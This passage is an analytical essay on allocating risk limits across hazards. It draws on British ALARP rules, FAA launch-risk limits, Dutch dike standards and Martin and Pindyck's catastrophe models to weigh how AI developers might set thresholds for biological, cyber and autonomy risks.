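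Even then, the argument supports a ceiling on risk more clearly than equality. If nobody may face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, a regulator can leave one group at 1 in 20,000 and another at 1 in a million without violating anyone's right. The rules Waisman defends don't equalise risk either. They require an industry to reduce risk as far as it can without threatening its own survival, so workers are less safe where protection is expensive. The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner attack such rules for tolerating dangerous practices whenever making them safer would close plants. Waisman replies that an industry which does enough good overall should be allowed to continue.

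Adler (2008), in *Risk Equity: A New Proposal*, would judge a policy's fairness by its effect on people's whole lives, including their income, health and longevity, rather than by how it distributes individual risks. Someone who lives near a contaminated well may be rich, healthy and otherwise very safe, so equalising the risk from wells could take protection away from people who are worse off.

### Expensive protection, consent and dread

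Under equal marginal costs, some people are less safe only because protecting them is expensive. In its guidance to inspectors, HSE accepts that an old industrial plant may remain more dangerous than a similar new one, even after the owner has done everything reasonably practicable, because adding safety equipment later costs more. The plant's neighbours didn't choose its age. Viscusi could answer that the money needed to make the old plant as safe as a new one would save more people elsewhere, and that those people didn't choose their hazards either.

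How much risk is acceptable also depends on consent. HSE's upper limit on individual risk is ten times higher for workers than for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Workers may accept a danger in return for higher pay, whereas a plant's neighbours usually get nothing for bearing the risk. Kniesner and Viscusi add that people who mind risk less tend to take riskier jobs and live in cheaper, more dangerous areas. Forcing everyone to the same level of risk could leave some of these people worse off by their own standards.

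People dread some deaths more than others, and they mind more when someone is to blame. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, but thought higher values appropriate for risks people are especially averse to. In the late 1990s, the public's yearly risk of dying from gas use was only about 1 in 1.5 million, but HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks to save money.

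A regulator can account for most of these differences by weighting harms. If a dreaded death counts double, the regulator can equalise the cost of removing a unit of weighted harm. The equal-harm rule needs the same weights, because equal numbers of deaths wouldn't be equal harm, so weighting doesn't settle which rule is better. Weights also can't accommodate people who, as HSE notes, think certain hazards are morally unacceptable at any price.

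A regulator who gives extra weight to dread may also spend money on whichever hazard was most recently in the news. Viscusi recalls the discovery of trace amounts of benzene in Perrier water. The danger was not great, but he thinks the public probably overestimated it after the publicity, and Perrier never recovered its market share.

### When everyone faces the same catastrophes

Viscusi and his critics were writing about factories, roads and waste sites. Applying their arguments to AI thresholds is an inference, and whether it holds depends on who would be hurt.

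The complaint about expensive protection assumes that one group is near the hazard that is expensive to reduce and another is near the one that is cheap to reduce. But an engineered pandemic, an attack on power grids and an AI system beyond human control could all threaten much the same population. Each person then bears all three risks and has reason to care about their sum, like the single worker in Viscusi's model, who divides money among several dangers to one life. In the earlier example of gradual spending, the equal-harm rule left 15% more total harm for the same money. If that harm falls evenly on the same people, the rule makes every one of them worse off.

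The inference is weaker when different domains harm different people. Ordinary cybercrime mainly harms particular firms and their customers, while a pandemic might be worst for old people and countries with poor health services. A group heavily exposed to one domain could still argue for a limit on its risk, as the chromium workers could.

People can also object that AI developers and their customers get most of the benefits while everyone else shares the danger. This is a serious objection to the total risk that developers impose, but it is not a reason to divide that risk equally among biology, cyber and autonomy.

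Shared exposure also makes aversion to catastrophe relevant, which Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) treat separately from a preference for equal risk. A disaster that would kill either everyone or no one exposes everyone to the same risk, but it is also the largest possible catastrophe. HSE says society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. Anyone who shares this aversion has a reason to be stricter in the domain with the largest possible disasters, even if expected harm is the same in all three domains.

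### ALARP: a ceiling and a cost test

In Britain, HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for most workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for the public. Below one in a million, it doesn't usually ask for further reductions. Between these limits, the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE also proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 years.

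The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion between them".

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns this into a ratio. A firm can reject a measure if

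cost / benefit > F

where F is the disproportion factor. According to a draft from 2004, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist*, the factors that may count as gross start from just above 1 and depend on the circumstances. HSE has no formula for F, but believes that it should rise with the risk. Suppose a guard rail costs £3 million and is expected to prevent one death, which HSE values at £1 million. The ratio is 3, so the firm may refuse if F is 2 but must install the rail if F is 5. The firm's profits make no difference, because HSE does not consider whether a particular firm can afford a measure.

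If F were the same everywhere, firms would stop spending on safety at the same marginal cost for every hazard, and the cost test would be the equal-marginal-cost rule with a bias towards safety. An F that rises with risk moves the test part of the way towards equal risk. For example, if F is 8 for people facing a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 and 2 for people facing 1 in 500,000, firms must spend up to £8 million to prevent a death in the first group and £2 million in the second. People at high risk therefore have a stronger claim to protection, but they are not guaranteed equal safety regardless of cost.

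HSE's test isn't strictly marginal either. Under its guidance, a firm compares each option with the present situation, then chooses the lowest-risk option whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate. Suppose one option costs £2 million and prevents two deaths, while another costs £9 million and prevents three. The ratios are 1 and 3. If F is 4, both pass, and the firm must choose the second. Yet preventing the third death costs an extra £7 million, a ratio of 7. Read literally, the guidance can therefore require more than a marginal test would.

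The ceiling matters less in practice than the cost test. HSE admits that its individual limits "rarely bite", partly because most British industries do much better. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (not counting sea fishing), and about 1 in 390,000 in services. Both were well within the limit for workers, although the first was 30 times the second. HSE also said, in its document on nuclear risk, that other industries need not have precisely the same limits, since people may accept some hazards more readily than others.

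Applying ALARP to AI would require risk estimates that are hard to make. HSE says that using a higher F at higher risk partly makes up for imprecise estimates, but it warns that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely, severe events, and an AI catastrophe could be such an event.

A developer would also have to decide whether the ceiling covers each domain separately or all three together. HSE tells firms to look at the "full picture" rather than consider hazards in isolation. If a developer allowed each of the three AI domains a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, someone exposed to all three would face about 3 in 10,000, three times HSE's limit for the public. To keep that person within the limit, the developer would have to apply the ceiling to the combined risk, and could then use the cost test to decide how much risk to remove in each domain.

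## Rocket launches and Dutch flood defences

A failed rocket can hurt people on the ground through falling debris, toxic propellant, or a blast wave strong enough to break windows far away. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, capped the risk from each hazard separately until 2016, when it replaced the three caps with one cap on the total risk. The Dutch government faced a similar choice over its dikes, between tightening protection everywhere by the same factor and spending most where a euro prevents the most damage.

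### Three limits for one launch

The FAA measures the danger of a launch in expected casualties. Analysts estimate how likely the rocket is to fail, where the debris, gas or blast would go, and how many people would be in the way. A casualty is a death or an injury at Level 3 ("serious") or above on a six-level medical scale.

Before 2016, the limit for each hazard was 30 expected casualties per million launches. At that limit, debris from 100,000 identical launches would be expected to kill or seriously injure three people.

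In a Federal Register proposal (2014), the FAA explained the problem with separate limits for each hazard. A rocket with a risk of 30 in a million from each of the three hazards could fly, although its total risk was 90 in a million. A rocket with a risk of 31 in a million from debris and none from the other hazards needed a waiver, although it was about a third as dangerous.

The FAA had known about this problem for years. In 2000 it proposed a single limit of 30 in a million for all three hazards together, and commenters objected that this was too low. The FAA agreed that a limit on total risk would be ideal, but it had no historical data to justify a higher one. It also doubted that it could add the hazards up, because they injure people in different ways and cautious estimates for different hazards can contradict each other. The cautious assumption for a blast is that everyone is indoors,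 close to glass, while for a toxic cloud it is that some people are outdoors. Adding the two estimates would therefore count some people as both indoors and outdoors at the same time. So the FAA kept the figure of 30 in a million and applied it to each hazard separately.

### Why FAA changed its mind

By 2014 these objections looked weaker. The medical scale gave the FAA a common unit, since a Level 3 injury counts the same whether metal or gas causes it. Analysts could replace cautious assumptions about where people are with realistic ones. One hazard also usually dominates, so small errors in adding the figures hardly matter. For SpaceX's 2012 flight to the International Space Station, the estimate for debris was between 98 and 121 in a million, while toxic release was below 10 in a million and blast was close to zero.

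The US Air Force had set a precedent for the FAA in 2010 when, after more than 5,000 launches under the old limit, it moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for the three hazards combined. NASA made a similar change the same year. The FAA had also needed to waive its own limits for every commercial mission to the space station.

FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) set the new limit on the total at 1 in 10,000. The law allows FAA to regulate private launches only as far as necessary to protect the public, and FAA saw no evidence that private launches needed a stricter limit than the Air Force and NASA applied to their own launches. Blue Origin, a rocket company, asked for a limit ten times higher. FAA refused because too few launches had flown at such risks without casualties.

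The safety record of American launches is flawless, but it is weak evidence of whether they meet a limit this low. At 100 expected casualties per million launches, 5,000 launches would cause half a casualty on average. If the true risk were twice as high, there would still be a 37% chance of no casualties, assuming that casualties occur one at a time. ACTA, which builds tools for estimating launch risk, raised a similar objection about the few flights made under waivers, whose success it considered statistically irrelevant. The FAA replied that it was relying on analysis by the Air Force and NASA, not on those flights.

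ACTA also objected to the rounding. FAA writes the limit as 1 × 10⁻⁴, with one significant digit, so an estimate of 149 in a million rounds down to 100 and passes. FAA replies that the estimates are too rough for the difference to matter. Even after the Delta II rocket had launched 227 times and failed 9 times, valid methods gave failure probabilities from under 2% to over 4% for its next flight. This uncertainty is a good reason not to argue about 100 versus 149, but it doesn't justify resolving the doubt in the operator's favour every time.

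### What one limit does to costs

The pooled limit should make safety cheaper, although the FAA did not defend it on those grounds. Under one limit, and without the FAA needing to know any of the costs, an operator can do less about a hazard that is expensive to reduce and more about one that is cheap to reduce until the marginal costs are equal, as the equimarginal principle requires.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. A rocket starts with 120 in a million expected casualties from each hazard, and spending reduces each risk along the curve used earlier for gradual spending. The constant b, which measures the cost of protection, is $3 million for debris, $1 million for toxic release and $0.5 million for blast. The pooled limit here is 90 in a million, the sum of the three old limits, so that the effect of pooling is not mixed with the effect of a higher limit.

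| Hazard | Risk left, separate limits | Cost | Risk left, one limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | 30 | $4.16m | 60 | $2.08m |
| Toxic release | 30 | $1.39m | 20 | $1.79m |
| Blast | 30 | $0.69m | 10 | $1.24m |
| Total | 90 | $6.24m | 90 | $5.11m |

With separate limits, removing the last one-in-a-million of risk costs $100,000 for debris and about $17,000 for blast. With a single limit, it costs $50,000 for every hazard. The public faces the same total risk under both arrangements, but the operator pays 18% less with the single limit.

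Few real launches come near the limit on all three hazards. FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* describes a Falcon 9 flight with a total risk of 86 in a million, even after visitors and press were evacuated from the launch base. Almost all of that risk came from debris, mostly from the first stage flying back to land. The old limits allowed such a launch a risk of only about 30 in a million without a waiver, while the new limit allows 100, or 149 with the rounding.

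Pooling therefore keeps total permitted risk about the same only for a launch that would have used all three old allowances in full. For a launch with one dominant hazard, the permitted risk more than triples. The change in practice was smaller because the FAA was already granting waivers.

FAA estimated that the new rule would save industry and government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million over ten years, all of it from reduced paperwork. It expected operators to avoid 38 waiver requests, each costing the operator $137,000 to $195,000 to prepare and FAA $81,000 to $244,000 to process. FAA also expected fewer delays and cancelled launches, but had too little data to estimate those savings. It did not estimate savings from a better choice of safety measures, so the rule provides no evidence of how large the gain in the table would be in practice.

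### What FAA kept separate

A limit on the total risk to the public could still leave a few people in great danger, so the FAA also limits the risk to each person. In 2016 the limit for expendable rockets was one in a million per launch for each of three hazards, so a person exposed to all three could face a risk of three in a million. As in force in August 2026, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* applies the one-in-a-million limit to the three hazards combined. The limit for staff at neighbouring launch operations is ten times as high.

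The FAA's new rule combined the hazards but set separate limits for launch and re-entry, each 1 in 10,000. The old rule had put the debris risk from both under a single limit. An operator checks its spacecraft in orbit before bringing it down, so re-entry is a new decision. The drawback is that an operator who can make a launch safer very cheaply can't use that to offset a higher risk at re-entry.

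The current rule also has a separate provision for the worst failures. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it occurred, the operator must be able to abort the flight or show that the vehicle is reliable enough. A launch can meet the limit on total expected casualties and still fail this test.

### Van Dantzig's dike

In February 1953 a flood in the south-west of the Netherlands killed more than 1,800 people and cost about 10% of the country's gross domestic product. The state's Delta Committee asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. Eijgenraam and colleagues (2014), in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, describe his 1956 paper as the start of operations research in the country. He balanced the cost of a higher dike against the flood damage it would prevent.

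In a simple version of the model, raising a dike by u centimetres costs b per centimetre, and every centimetre lowers the yearly chance of a flood by the same percentage. The chance starts at P₀ and falls to P = P₀ · exp(−αu). If a flood does damage V and the discount rate is δ, the total cost is

b·u + P·V/δ

The first term is the cost of construction. The second is the expected damage in all future years, converted to today's money. The total is lowest when one more centimetre costs exactly as much as the damage it prevents:

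b = αPV/δ

Engineers usually think in terms of K, the cost of making floods ten times less likely. In this model K = 2.3b/α, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10, so the condition becomes

P·V = δK/2.3

The left side is the expected damage per year at the best height. It depends on the cost of protection and the discount rate, but not on how much there is to protect. If protection costs ten times as much in one region as in another, the best plan leaves the costlier region with ten times the expected damage. Similarly, in the formula for AI safeguard tiers, a costlier tier starts at a higher level of harm.

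The condition also gives the best standard directly:

1/P = (2.3/δ) · V/K

With the Dutch government's discount rate of 5.5%, the multiplier 2.3/δ is about 42. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) used a much fuller model, with economic growth, climate change and fixed construction costs, and found a multiplier of 38. A small place can warrant a strict standard if protecting it costs little. A flood around the town of Zutphen would do €6.6 billion of damage, compared with €75 billion in an area near Rotterdam. But Zutphen is so cheap to protect that its best standard is 1 in 8,700 a year, not far from the 1 in 13,700 for the area near Rotterdam.

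Decades later, Eijgenraam found that van Dantzig's solution was wrong and his treatment of timing incomplete. Van Dantzig kept the designed chance of a flood constant, but the acceptable chance has to fall as the economy grows, because the same flood destroys more. Fixed costs also affect the timing, because they make it cheaper to raise a dike a lot at long intervals than a little every year. The chance of a flood therefore drops sharply after each upgrade and then rises slowly until the next one.

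The legal standard is a trigger, much like a capability threshold. Kind sets it at a level that a dike will pass about 20 years before its risk reaches the maximum worth tolerating, because large dike projects take about that long.

### From equal damage to equal marginal cost

The Delta Committee applied van Dantzig's method only to Central Holland, where it arrived at a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year. It set standards for the rest of the coast by comparing the potential damage there with that in Central Holland, ignoring the cost of building dikes. If a region with half as much to lose as Central Holland is allowed to flood twice as often, the expected damage is the same in both places. The coastal standards therefore came close to the equal-harm rule.

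The river standards came instead from a 1993 committee that was worried about the environmental damage dike works had done along the rivers. It considered only two standards, 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, and chose the stricter one.

Kind's figures let us compare the two rules for the Betuwe and the Kromme Rijn area, two river areas with the same legal standard of 1 in 1,250. Floods would do similar damage in both areas, but protecting the Betuwe costs ten times as much because its dikes are very long. The damage, the costs and the standards under equal marginal cost in the table are Kind's. The equal-harm standards are calculated from them, keeping the combined expected damage of the two areas unchanged.

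| | Betuwe | Kromme Rijn |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from a flood in 2050 | €70.8 billion | €90.7 billion |
| Cost of making floods ten times rarer | €850 million | €82 million |
| Standard, equal marginal cost | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 41,800 |
| Expected damage a year | €26.2 million | €2.2 million |
| Standard, equal harm | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 6,400 |
| Expected damage a year | €14.2 million | €14.2 million |

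Moving from equal marginal cost to equal harm costs an extra €227 million in the Betuwe and saves €67 million in the Kromme Rijn area, if costs rise steadily with each tenfold step. The government would pay €160 million more overall and prevent no additional damage. At the equal-harm standards, avoiding a euro of yearly damage takes about €26 of investment in the Betuwe and €2.50 in the Kromme Rijn area. At Kind's standards it takes €14 and €16, which aren't exactly equal because his full model includes factors this calculation leaves out.

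Efficient flood standards would leave some people less safe than others. Based on Kind's estimates of deaths and of people affected, the average person in the Betuwe's flood zone would have a yearly risk of drowning of about 1 in 1.8 million, compared with 1 in 56 million in the Kromme Rijn area. The people of the Betuwe would be less safe only because their dikes are long, which makes protecting them expensive. This is the complaint described in the previous section, although here even the higher risk is tiny.

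### The cost of tightening everything

In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter. The population had almost doubled since 1953 and the economy had grown fivefold. Eijgenraam and colleagues estimated that the recommendation would cost €11.5 billion. They found that stricter standards were worth the money in only three regions, and that limiting them to those regions would save about €7.8 billion. In 2012 the responsible minister accepted their results as a basis for legislation.

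The efficient plan saves that €7.8 billion partly by providing somewhat less safety. The authors say that two-thirds of the benefits of the proposed improvements fall in the three regions. If they mean the improvements in the committee's plan, the remaining €3.7 billion buys two-thirds of the benefit, and the €7.8 billion would have bought the other third at about four times the cost per unit. The least-cost theorem holds total safety fixed, so its saving must be smaller than €7.8 billion.

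A uniform tenfold tightening also differs from the equal-harm rule. It multiplies every standard by the same number, so it preserves any existing imbalances. Kind found large imbalances, with standards too lax along the Rhine and Meuse and relatively strict in the north and south-west.

### A minimum for every resident

Besides the cost-benefit analysis, the Dutch government commissioned a study of the risk of death to individuals and groups, and the law in force since January 2017 uses both. It entitles everyone behind a primary dike to a basic level of protection. By 2050, the dikes must keep each person's yearly risk of death from flooding to no more than 1 in 100,000. The standard is stricter where a flood could kill many people at once or where the economic damage justifies it.

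The minimum makes no difference in the Betuwe, where Kind's efficient standard keeps the average risk far below the legal maximum. It can matter where few people live and floods are deep. In the east of Zuid-Beveland, in the south-west, Kind expects a flood to affect 5,488 people and kill 132 of them. His efficient standard there is 1 in 1,100, which gives the average person a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 46,000, more than twice the legal maximum. On these figures, meeting the minimum would require a standard of about 1 in 2,400.

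The extra protection would cost roughly €89 million and prevent €2.2 million of damage a year, worth about €39 million today at the 5.5% discount rate. The guarantee therefore costs some €50 million more than it saves, or about €9,000 for each person in the flood zone. Kind's damage figures already count every death at about €7 million, so this money buys something that the cost-benefit analysis doesn't value: the assurance that nobody falls below the minimum. (These are averages for a whole area. The law works with more local estimates, and its standard for a particular stretch of dike can be different.)

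Like the FAA's launch rule and the British ALARP approach, Dutch law caps individual risk and leaves more room for efficiency below the cap.

### What these regulators could measure

Neither regulator had many disasters to count. No member of the American public had been hurt in an orbital launch, and the last great Dutch flood was in 1953. But both had records of frequent smaller events and a physical model that connects these events to the disaster. Rockets fail often enough for analysts to estimate a failure rate, and analysts can calculate where the pieces will land. For floods, they can use the many times rivers have run high to estimate how much rarer each extra centimetre of water is.

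These models can be wrong too. When Dutch engineers calculated the real chances of flooding, they were on average two to five times higher than the legal standards suggested. One reason was that the engineers had underestimated how easily water can wash away the sand beneath a dike.

AI developers can count smaller events, such as how often a model helps a tester with a dangerous task, but they have no equally reliable way to turn those counts into an estimate of deaths. Koessler and colleagues would therefore rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

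Wide margins of error don't by themselves rule out the equal-marginal-cost rule. The 90% range around a typical Dutch standard spans a factor of ten, as wide as the range for the cybercrime estimate that Anterola and colleagues cite. Yet the ranking of the dike areas barely changes within that range, according to Kind. One reason is that many of the errors are shared. If economic growth is higher than expected, for example, the damage rises in every area and the ranking stays the same. But an error in an estimate of pandemic deaths is unrelated to any error in an estimate for cyber attacks, so the errors don't cancel when a developer compares the two risks.

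The Dutch also knew what safety costs. Deltares, a research institute, divided the country's main dikes into 652 sections and worked out the cheapest way to raise each one by each of 20 amounts. Its analysts looked for houses, roads and other obstacles at every metre along the dike. Its contracts came to about €4 million and other bodies spent several million more, which is very little compared with a saving of €7.8 billion. For AI there are only rough figures, such as the extra compute for OpenAI's monitoring, and no comparable curve of cost against safety. Even a good curve could soon be out of date because attackers, unlike the sea, can learn to evade the defences.

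Finally, each regulator had one unit of harm. The FAA counts serious injuries. The Dutch count euros, with about €7 million for a death, €100,000 for a serious injury and €2,500 for the distress of an evacuation. Some of these values are open to dispute. A survey found that people valued preventing a death by flooding at about €6 million, but preventing one on the roads at only €2.5 million. By Viscusi's argument for equal prices, the government would be wrong to act on both figures. Kind's 8% allowance for risk aversion is based on the assumption that the government would compensate people for 75% of their losses. With 50% compensation, the allowance would be 41%.

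But the Dutch applied the same values to every region, and all the regions face the same hazard, flooding. If €7 million is too low a value for a life, all the standards should be stricter, but their order would change little. In AI, changing the value of a life would change how strict the thresholds are in one domain relative to another, because biological attacks mainly threaten lives while much of the harm from cyber attacks is financial.

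A single limit on the total expected harm from a model would let an AI developer reduce harm wherever that is cheapest, as a launch operator can. It would also make errors in each estimate matter more. A developer that underestimates its biological risk would not only be too lax in biology, as it would be under separate limits, but also have room to accept more cyber risk. For launches, the government can check the operator's estimates by making its own, as the Air Force did for SpaceX's 2012 flight.

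Developers also get less notice than dike builders, who get about 20 years. OpenAI's new monitoring did not cover all of Astra's work with tools until 25 days before the official trigger.

The Dutch could calculate each region's standard separately because studies had shown that a flood in one region has little or no effect on the chance of a flood in another. AI domains aren't independent in this way, since the theft of a model's weights, for example, raises the risk in all of them.

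## Martin and Pindyck on several catastrophes at once

The Dutch could set each region's flood standard separately because the floods were independent, but independence isn't enough for much larger dangers. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that when catastrophes are large relative to the economy, the decision to avert one depends on what society does about the others, even if the events are unconnected. A government that adopts every measure whose benefit exceeds its cost when assessed alone can therefore avert the wrong set of catastrophes.

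The reason is that an extra dollar is worth less to people who are better off. One dike hardly changes how well off a country is, so the dike's engineers can ignore this effect. Preventing a global catastrophe can make people much better off in the future, while a tax large enough to pay for it makes them noticeably poorer. Both changes affect how much the next preventive measure is worth.

### Benefits add and costs multiply

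Martin and Pindyck express benefits and costs as shares of consumption. The benefit of averting a catastrophe, w, is the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert it. The cost, τ, is the permanent tax on consumption that would pay for averting it. The parameter η measures risk aversion. An extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much if η is 2, and a sixteenth as much if η is 4. Economists who study financial markets usually put η between 2 and 5.

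In one of their examples, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a known future date. With η = 2, society would give up a third of its consumption to avert one of them if the other didn't exist. When both are coming, it would give up 40% to avert either one, because it expects to be poorer and so places a higher value on the consumption it can save. Once it has averted one, averting the other is again worth only a third. If each costs 35% to avert, each passes a cost-benefit test that compares 35% with 40%, but society should avert only one.

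The full model has many types of catastrophe. Each type strikes at random and permanently cuts consumption by a random fraction. To find the best set to avert, Martin and Pindyck convert w and τ into units of utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

When η is 2, these become B = w/(1 − w) and K = τ/(1 − τ). The best set is the one with the highest value of

V = (1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

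where the sum and the product cover the catastrophes in the set. Averting nothing gives V = 1.

The benefits of averting catastrophes add because each type contributes a fixed amount to the rate at which society expects to lose welfare, and averting it removes that amount. Costs multiply because each tax takes a share of the consumption left after earlier taxes, so two taxes of 15% leave 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of consumption.

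Suppose there are three identical catastrophes with w = 0.20, τ = 0.15 and η = 2. Then B is 0.25 and K is about 0.176 for each.

| Number averted | 1 + sum of the Bs | Product of the (1 + K)s | V | Worth of the last one averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.176 | 1.063 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.384 | 1.084 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.628 | 1.075 | 14.3% |

Each catastrophe passes the test on its own, since 20% is more than 15%, but the best choice is to avert two and not the third. The last column shows the share of consumption that society would give up to avert one more catastrophe, given those it has already averted. For the third, this share is 14.3%, which is less than the 15% cost.

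### Finding the best set

A government that starts with the most valuable measure and adds others while they help can miss the best set. Martin and Pindyck give an example with one catastrophe that is worth 50% of consumption to avert and costs 33%, and two others that are worth 37.5% each and cost 20% each. The first is the best single choice, with V = 1.33. Adding one of the others raises V to 1.39, but adding both lowers it to 1.37, so the government stops at two. Averting only the two smaller ones would give 1.41. Choosing in order of value can therefore fail even without the fixed budget of the earlier example.

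In general, the only sure way to choose which catastrophes to avert is to compare every combination, and seven catastrophes have 128 combinations. Two rules reduce the number to compare. Society should never avert a catastrophe when doing so costs more than it is worth, and if it averts one catastrophe, it should also avert any other that is both cheaper to avert and more worth averting.

Small catastrophes cause the same difficulty if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces many identical catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Society should avert 17 of them if η is 2, but only six if η is 4.

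The result depends on the model's assumptions. If η is 1, the ordinary test works and society should avert every catastrophe that passes it. A referee pointed out that the test also works if catastrophes and the measures against them both change the growth rate of consumption instead of its level. Martin and Pindyck accept this but think modeling costs that way is much less reasonable.

### When society can reduce a risk partway

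Society treats the three identical catastrophes differently because it has to avert each one completely or not at all. Martin and Pindyck also consider measures that reduce a catastrophe's likelihood by any share p, which gives a benefit of pB. The best policy then depends on how the cost rises with p.

In one version, reducing the likelihood of a catastrophe in two steps costs the same as doing it in one. Society should then normally reduce the likelihood of at most one catastrophe partway, and either avert each of the others completely or leave it alone. The three identical catastrophes are an exception because none is a better choice than the others. By the paper's formula, society should avert the equivalent of about 2.15 of them and can divide the effort as it likes. It could avert two and make the third 15% less likely, or make all three 72% less likely. Either way, V is about 1.084,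 which is hardly better than averting two.

In the other version, the first reduction costs almost nothing and the last is prohibitively expensive. Society should then reduce every catastrophe partway, until

kⱼ′ / Bⱼ = 1 / (1 + Σ pᵢBᵢ) for every catastrophe j

where k is the logarithm of 1 + K and kⱼ′ is the marginal cost of a further reduction. The right side is the same for every catastrophe, so this is the equimarginal principle again. If the marginal cost rises steadily, identical catastrophes get identical treatment.

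Society therefore has a reason to treat identical risks differently only when it can't finely adjust its measures. In that case, the equal-harm rule would require averting all three catastrophes or none. Averting all three instead of two is as bad as losing about 0.8% of consumption forever. If the catastrophes threaten the same people, that loss doesn't make protection more equal between them.

The equal-marginal-cost rule still holds, but analysts have to measure every cost and benefit with the other policies in place. Suppose one team values biological safeguards assuming there are no cyber safeguards, while another values cyber safeguards assuming the biological ones are in place. If averting the biological catastrophe is worth 20% of consumption, the first team's benefit estimates are too high by a factor of 1.25 relative to the second's. The two teams could then report equal marginal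 costs when the true ones differ.

This correction is often small for AI thresholds. A safeguard tier that costs $400 million a year uses less than 0.01% of American consumption, and a factor of 1.25 is minor compared with errors of tenfold or more in the harm estimates. If all the teams make the same mistake, it also affects every domain by the same factor, as a change in λ would, and does not change the ratios between the triggers. The interdependence matters more for drastic measures, such as giving up a technology that would have raised everyone's income by several percent.

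### Seven catastrophes, roughly estimated

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven real dangers. They call their figures speculative and largely illustrative, especially for terrorism and pandemics. The average losses in this table follow from their parameters and include deaths, which they convert into lost consumption. "Yes" means the catastrophe belongs to the best set.

| Catastrophe | Average frequency | Average loss | Cost, τ | Benefit, η = 2 | Avert? | Benefit, η = 4 | Avert? |
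|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | Once in 50 years | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | Once in 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | Once in 25 years | 5.6% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | Once in 25 years | 3.0% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | Once in 6 years | 1.0% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
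| Storms | Once in 7 years | 1.0% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | Once in 33 years | 1.0% | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

All seven catastrophes pass the ordinary test at both levels of risk aversion, but society should avert only five of them when η is 2 and four when η is 4.

As η rises, averting the climate catastrophe becomes more valuable relative to averting bioterrorism. Multiplying frequency by average loss gives an expected loss of 0.12% of consumption a year from bioterrorism and 0.08% from climate, so bioterrorism does 50% more harm on average. With η = 2, averting either is worth about the same. With η = 4, averting the climate catastrophe is worth more than twice as much, because it causes rare but very large losses, and people need money most when they have just lost a lot of it.

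A regulator who set thresholds at equal expected losses would be stricter about the climate risk than about bioterrorism by one measure of harm and laxer by another. If the two were AI domains with the same expected loss and η were 4, people would still have good reason to pay more to remove the risk with the larger disasters. The equal-harm rule therefore makes harm equal in the sense that matters to them only if the regulator also allows for the size of each event.

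The model only works for events up to a certain size. If near-total losses are too likely, expected utility is undefined, so the rule cannot be applied to dangers such as human extinction.

### Lost lives

The 2015 calculations use a crude shortcut that treats deaths as lost consumption, so a catastrophe that kills 1% of the population counts the same as a 5% fall in everyone's consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2020) model deaths directly in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*. In their model, a pandemic kills a random fraction of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. They value a life at seven times lifetime consumption, which is in the middle of the range of estimates for the value of a statistical life. With η = 2, a pandemic that kills 5% of people is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

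Assuming η = 3, Martin and Pindyck estimate that society should be willing to give up around 10% of its consumption to end the risk of pandemics like the Spanish flu, if one strikes every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. About 40% of that value exists only because society also faces the risk of severe economic slumps. Ending the risk of slumps is worth about 23% of consumption, and ending both risks is worth less than the sum of the two figures.

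The 2015 selection rule doesn't hold once catastrophes can kill. Deaths divide the population into two groups with different levels of welfare, and the formula with sums and products no longer applies. The government instead has to work out total welfare under each combination of policies.

The large figures depend heavily on the value of a life, which researchers infer from choices about small risks. Multiplying that value by the US population gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck accept that this overstates what society would pay to avoid mass deaths. If a life is instead valued at two or three times lifetime consumption, the willingness to pay to end pandemics falls to between 4% and 9% of consumption. That is still at least $500 billion a year for the United States, whose Centers for Disease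 Control and Prevention had a budget of about $8 billion in 2018.

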